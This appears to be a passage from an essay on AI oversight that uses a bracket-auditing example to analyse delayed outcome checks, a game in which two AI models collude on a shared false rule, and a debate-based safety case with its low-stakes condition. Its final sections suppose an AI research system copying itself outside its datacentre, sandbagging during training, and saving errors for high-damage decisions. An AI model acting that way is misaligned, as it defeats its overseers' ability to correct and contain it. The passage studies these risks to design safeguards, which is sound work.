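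The correction also arrives two years late, so it applies to an attempt by a model the firm may no longer use. With such a long delay, retraining the judge usually makes more sense. An engineer who misunderstands corrosion will misjudge arguments from new and old models alike, so correcting her improves the reward for whichever model the firm is training.

### A two-year audit of a model that changes every three months

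Suppose the firm approves and fits 1,000 brackets every three months and then replaces the model with a newly trained version. As before, 90% of brackets survive when the argument is sound, and 60% survive when it contains an error the engineer shares. At first, a quarter of the approved arguments contain this error. The error makes arguments more appealing to the engineer, so training raises the share by five percentage points with each new version.

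| Version | Months in use | Approved arguments with the error | Brackets that will survive | Audit results arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 25% | 82.5% | Months 24–27 |
| 5 | 12–15 | 45% | 76.5% | Months 36–39 |
| 9 | 24–27 | 65% | 70.5% | Months 48–51 |

The first 50 audits should find about nine cracks. If every argument had been sound, the firm would expect five, and would see nine or more by chance about 6% of the time. By month 30, it has 100 results and about 18 cracks. It would expect 10 if the arguments were sound, and would see 18 or more by chance only about 1% of the time. The firm now has good reason to think the engineer is approving bad arguments.

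By then it has fitted 10,000 brackets, 4,750 of them because of arguments with the shared error. About 1,900 of those will crack within two years, compared with 475 if the arguments had been sound. The audits also understate the problem because they describe versions 1 and 2. They suggest a survival rate of 82%, but the rate for the most recently fitted brackets is 69%.

Auditing more brackets would not help much. If the firm inspected all 1,000 from the first three months, it would have 100 results within about nine days of month 24, but it would still have to wait two years for those results to start arriving. Earlier measurements, such as crack length after six months, could give a quicker warning if they predict the final result well. Brackets that break outright would also reveal the problem sooner.

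Once the firm knows about the error, it still has to identify which arguments contain it. If ten of 25 brackets with similar arguments cracked, that would be a strong clue, but somebody would still have to notice what those arguments have in common. The corrected judge can then immediately stop rewarding the error in the current model. But if version 3 introduced a different error that the engineer also shares, the first audits of it arrive only in month 30.

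### A trickle of tests

Late outcomes might also help when AI models judge one another. A researcher who works on markets for AI-generated mathematics suggested this in reply to Hubinger's comparison of AI training with science and markets. The researcher imagines arguments as points in a huge network. AI agents try to discover new points and the links between them, reveal what they find, and tell each other which contributions were useful. The reward depends on these judgements.

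If the system that assigns the reward has no access to the real network, the agents can all earn high rewards by describing the same false network. Every agent might, for example, swap the results for dry and wet tests. Their arguments would still agree with each other, so neither a consistency check nor a vote would reveal the mistake. Keeping the agents close to a reasonable starting model makes this less likely. The researcher proposed settling a small, steady number of the claims by experiment and using the results in the reward, which should rule out these shared falsehoods. The researcher described this as a hypothesis and had not tested it, even on artificial data.

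A simple game suggests that the small number of late outcomes may need a lot of weight. Two models follow the same false rule, and a firm tests 5% of claims. The models earn one point whenever they agree on an untested claim, and w points for a correct answer on a tested one.

| One model's choice while the other follows the false rule | Average reward per claim |
|---|---|
| Keep following the false rule | 0.95 |
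| Switch to the truth | 0.05w |

With w = 1, both models would get more reward if they switched together, but a model that switches alone sees its reward fall from 0.95 to 0.05. Switching alone increases a model's reward only if w is greater than 19. Retraining the judge would also solve this, since a judge that has learned the truth from the tests need not reward agreement on a false rule.

It also has to be hard to predict which claims the firm will test. Otherwise the models can give accurate answers about those claims and keep applying their false rule to the rest. For claims that nobody can test, the firm still has to rely on transfer from the claims it can test.

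### When late correction is enough

Late correction works if the firm can afford the mistakes that the judge lets through before the correction arrives. Buhl and colleagues, in their safety case based on debate, state a version of this condition that they take from Christiano. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost compared with the best choice, and let k be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions compared with a system that always does what its developers want is at most of the order of:

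ρk√T

The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as T grows, while doubling either the cost of an error or the delay doubles the limit.

In the bracket example, suppose a wrong approval costs at most $5,000. If the engineer recognises an error, the firm can correct it when it trains the next version, after 1,000 decisions, so ρk is $5 million. The firm finds the error she shares only after about 10,000 decisions, so ρk for that error is $50 million. The expected loss is smaller, about $7 million for the 1,425 extra cracks, because most of the approvals are right or lucky. A company with thousands of offshore pumps might accept that loss in return for faster training, but it could bankrupt a small workshop.

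The safety case concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Its argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. When debaters play this way, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps the error rate from rising too far.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

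In the third part, human judges keep using debates to evaluate the system's answers and actions during use, and the developer keeps retraining the system on the results. The reward doesn't depend on outcomes, so the delay k can be short for errors that a debate can expose. If the judges share a mistake, k for that mistake is the time it takes for an outcome to reveal it.

For the fourth part, Buhl and colleagues restrict what the system can do. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back a research report, and the developers reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements and assume that the system is not extremely superhuman. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, partly because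 developers can't rule out that a model deliberately avoids some strategies during training.

A single irreversible error defeats the argument. If the research system managed to copy itself to an outside computer, retraining the original the next day would not bring the copy back. The harm from that one decision, ρ, could equal everything at stake, so ρk would not be small even if the developer retrained after every decision. A low error rate doesn't solve this. With a 0.1% chance of such an error on each decision, the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions is 63%. The rate is also an average, so a system with a harmful goal could behave well almost all the time and make errors only on the decisions where they would do the most damage.

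The firm has the same problem if one of its pumps keeps water out of a mine where people are working. An audit can stop the engineer from approving the same bad argument again, but it can't save the miners. The firm could instead install a second pump that starts when the first one fails, so that the mine stays dry if a wrongly approved bracket breaks. The two pumps' brackets should have different designs, because if they shared one, a single error in the argument for it could lead to both breaking.
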